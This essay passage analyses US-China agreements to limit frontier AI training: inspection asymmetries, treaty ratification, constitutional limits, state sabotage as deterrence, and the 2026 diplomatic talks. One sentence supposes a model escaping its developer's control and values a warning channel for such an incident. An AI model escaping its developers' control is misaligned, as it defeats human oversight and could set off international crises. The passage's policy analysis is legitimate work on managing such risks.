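Open societies are easier to inspect. Chinese officials can learn a lot about American data centres from newspapers, planning applications and company accounts, and American engineers can talk to journalists. Suppose China would detect American cheating 80% of the time, and the United States would detect Chinese cheating 30% of the time. If it takes a 40% chance of detection to deter cheating, the agreement would deter the United States but not China. A democracy therefore needs stricter formal inspections than its rival does, and has to accept the same inspections at home. But openness also helps in negotiations, because a promise is easier to believe from a country that would struggle to break it secretly.

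Legislatures can refuse to ratify a treaty. In the United States, ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all attend. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although the president had signed it and the country had already stopped testing. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it just as easily.

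A newly elected president can also reverse a country's commitments. President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A halt lasting 20 years would have to survive five presidential elections. Dictators break promises too. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty, which banned such weapons but had no inspections. But a dictator's partners don't have to predict who will win the next election. Congress could guard against reversals by writing the limits into ordinary law, as it did when it carried out an international agreement by banning chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A new president could then leave the treaty, but the domestic ban would remain until Congress repealed it.

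Foreign inspectors in the United States would also have to respect constitutional rights. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that a treaty can't authorise what the Constitution forbids. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required the government to get a warrant if a site's owner refused to admit inspectors. It also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention contains no such exception. A warrant for a large data centre should be easy to get within 24 hours, but a law that let the president turn inspectors away would give China a good reason to do the same.

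Property rights are less of an obstacle. Under MIRI's draft, private owners would keep their large data centres, and the government could pay compensation for anything it took. Companies' fear of losing trade secrets may be harder to overcome. Belfield recalls that this fear led American drug companies to lobby against inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s.

The research provisions in MIRI's draft fit a democracy worst. Each country would punish people for doing or sharing forbidden research, and inspectors might interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Monitoring so few people is feasible, but it fails the fourth test, as does the tracking of researchers in MIRI's halting proposal. American courts would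 probably reject much of the ban on publishing. China's government could enforce both the monitoring and the ban more easily, so the two sides would be making promises that only China could fully keep.

### Sanctions and sabotage

The mildest penalty for cheating is that the rival starts racing again. Countries can also impose sanctions, and MIRI's draft allows the council to demand more monitoring or make the violator hand over chips. Sanctions work best against small countries. The United States and China trade so much that each would hurt itself by sanctioning the other, and either could veto a decision by the council.

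*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on a harsher threat that needs no treaty. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities.

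Sabotage is attractive because it does not require trust, Senate votes or a rival's permission to inspect. Fear of sabotage might also make an agreement more appealing, since inspections are a much safer way to reassure a rival.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a saboteur has to act before a rival's project succeeds, without knowing how close it is. A government that fears missing its chance might strike too early. A state can also sabotage only the projects it has found, so it would still need good detection. And a leader might not believe that a rival would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

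The nuclear record gives some support to both sides. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into its secret programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors. Sabotage can delay a programme, but it may leave the saboteur less able to see what happens next.

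It also fits poorly with democratic control. Voters can't judge covert attacks, and an open attack on China could start a war that Congress never approved.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but not about limits on training it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in late September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November, and a way to contact each other about AI incidents. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one still uses "AI".

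On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to agree to new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the contact channel or what would happen after an alert.

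The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Afterwards Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. In the comments to CNBC that AsiaOne reported, Bessent did not say whether the promised session of the AI dialogue had taken place.

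The military promise would be very hard to check, because an inspector can't tell from a weapon or a data centre whether an officer will make the decision. The contact channel is more useful because, if a model escaped its developer's control, a quick warning could stop the other government from mistaking the result for an attack. Sharing test methods could also help the two governments form similar views of the danger, which matters a great deal in the game above.

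Both governments are still competing. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new controls among several threats to the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither has publicly offered to limit a training run or to admit the other's inspectors.
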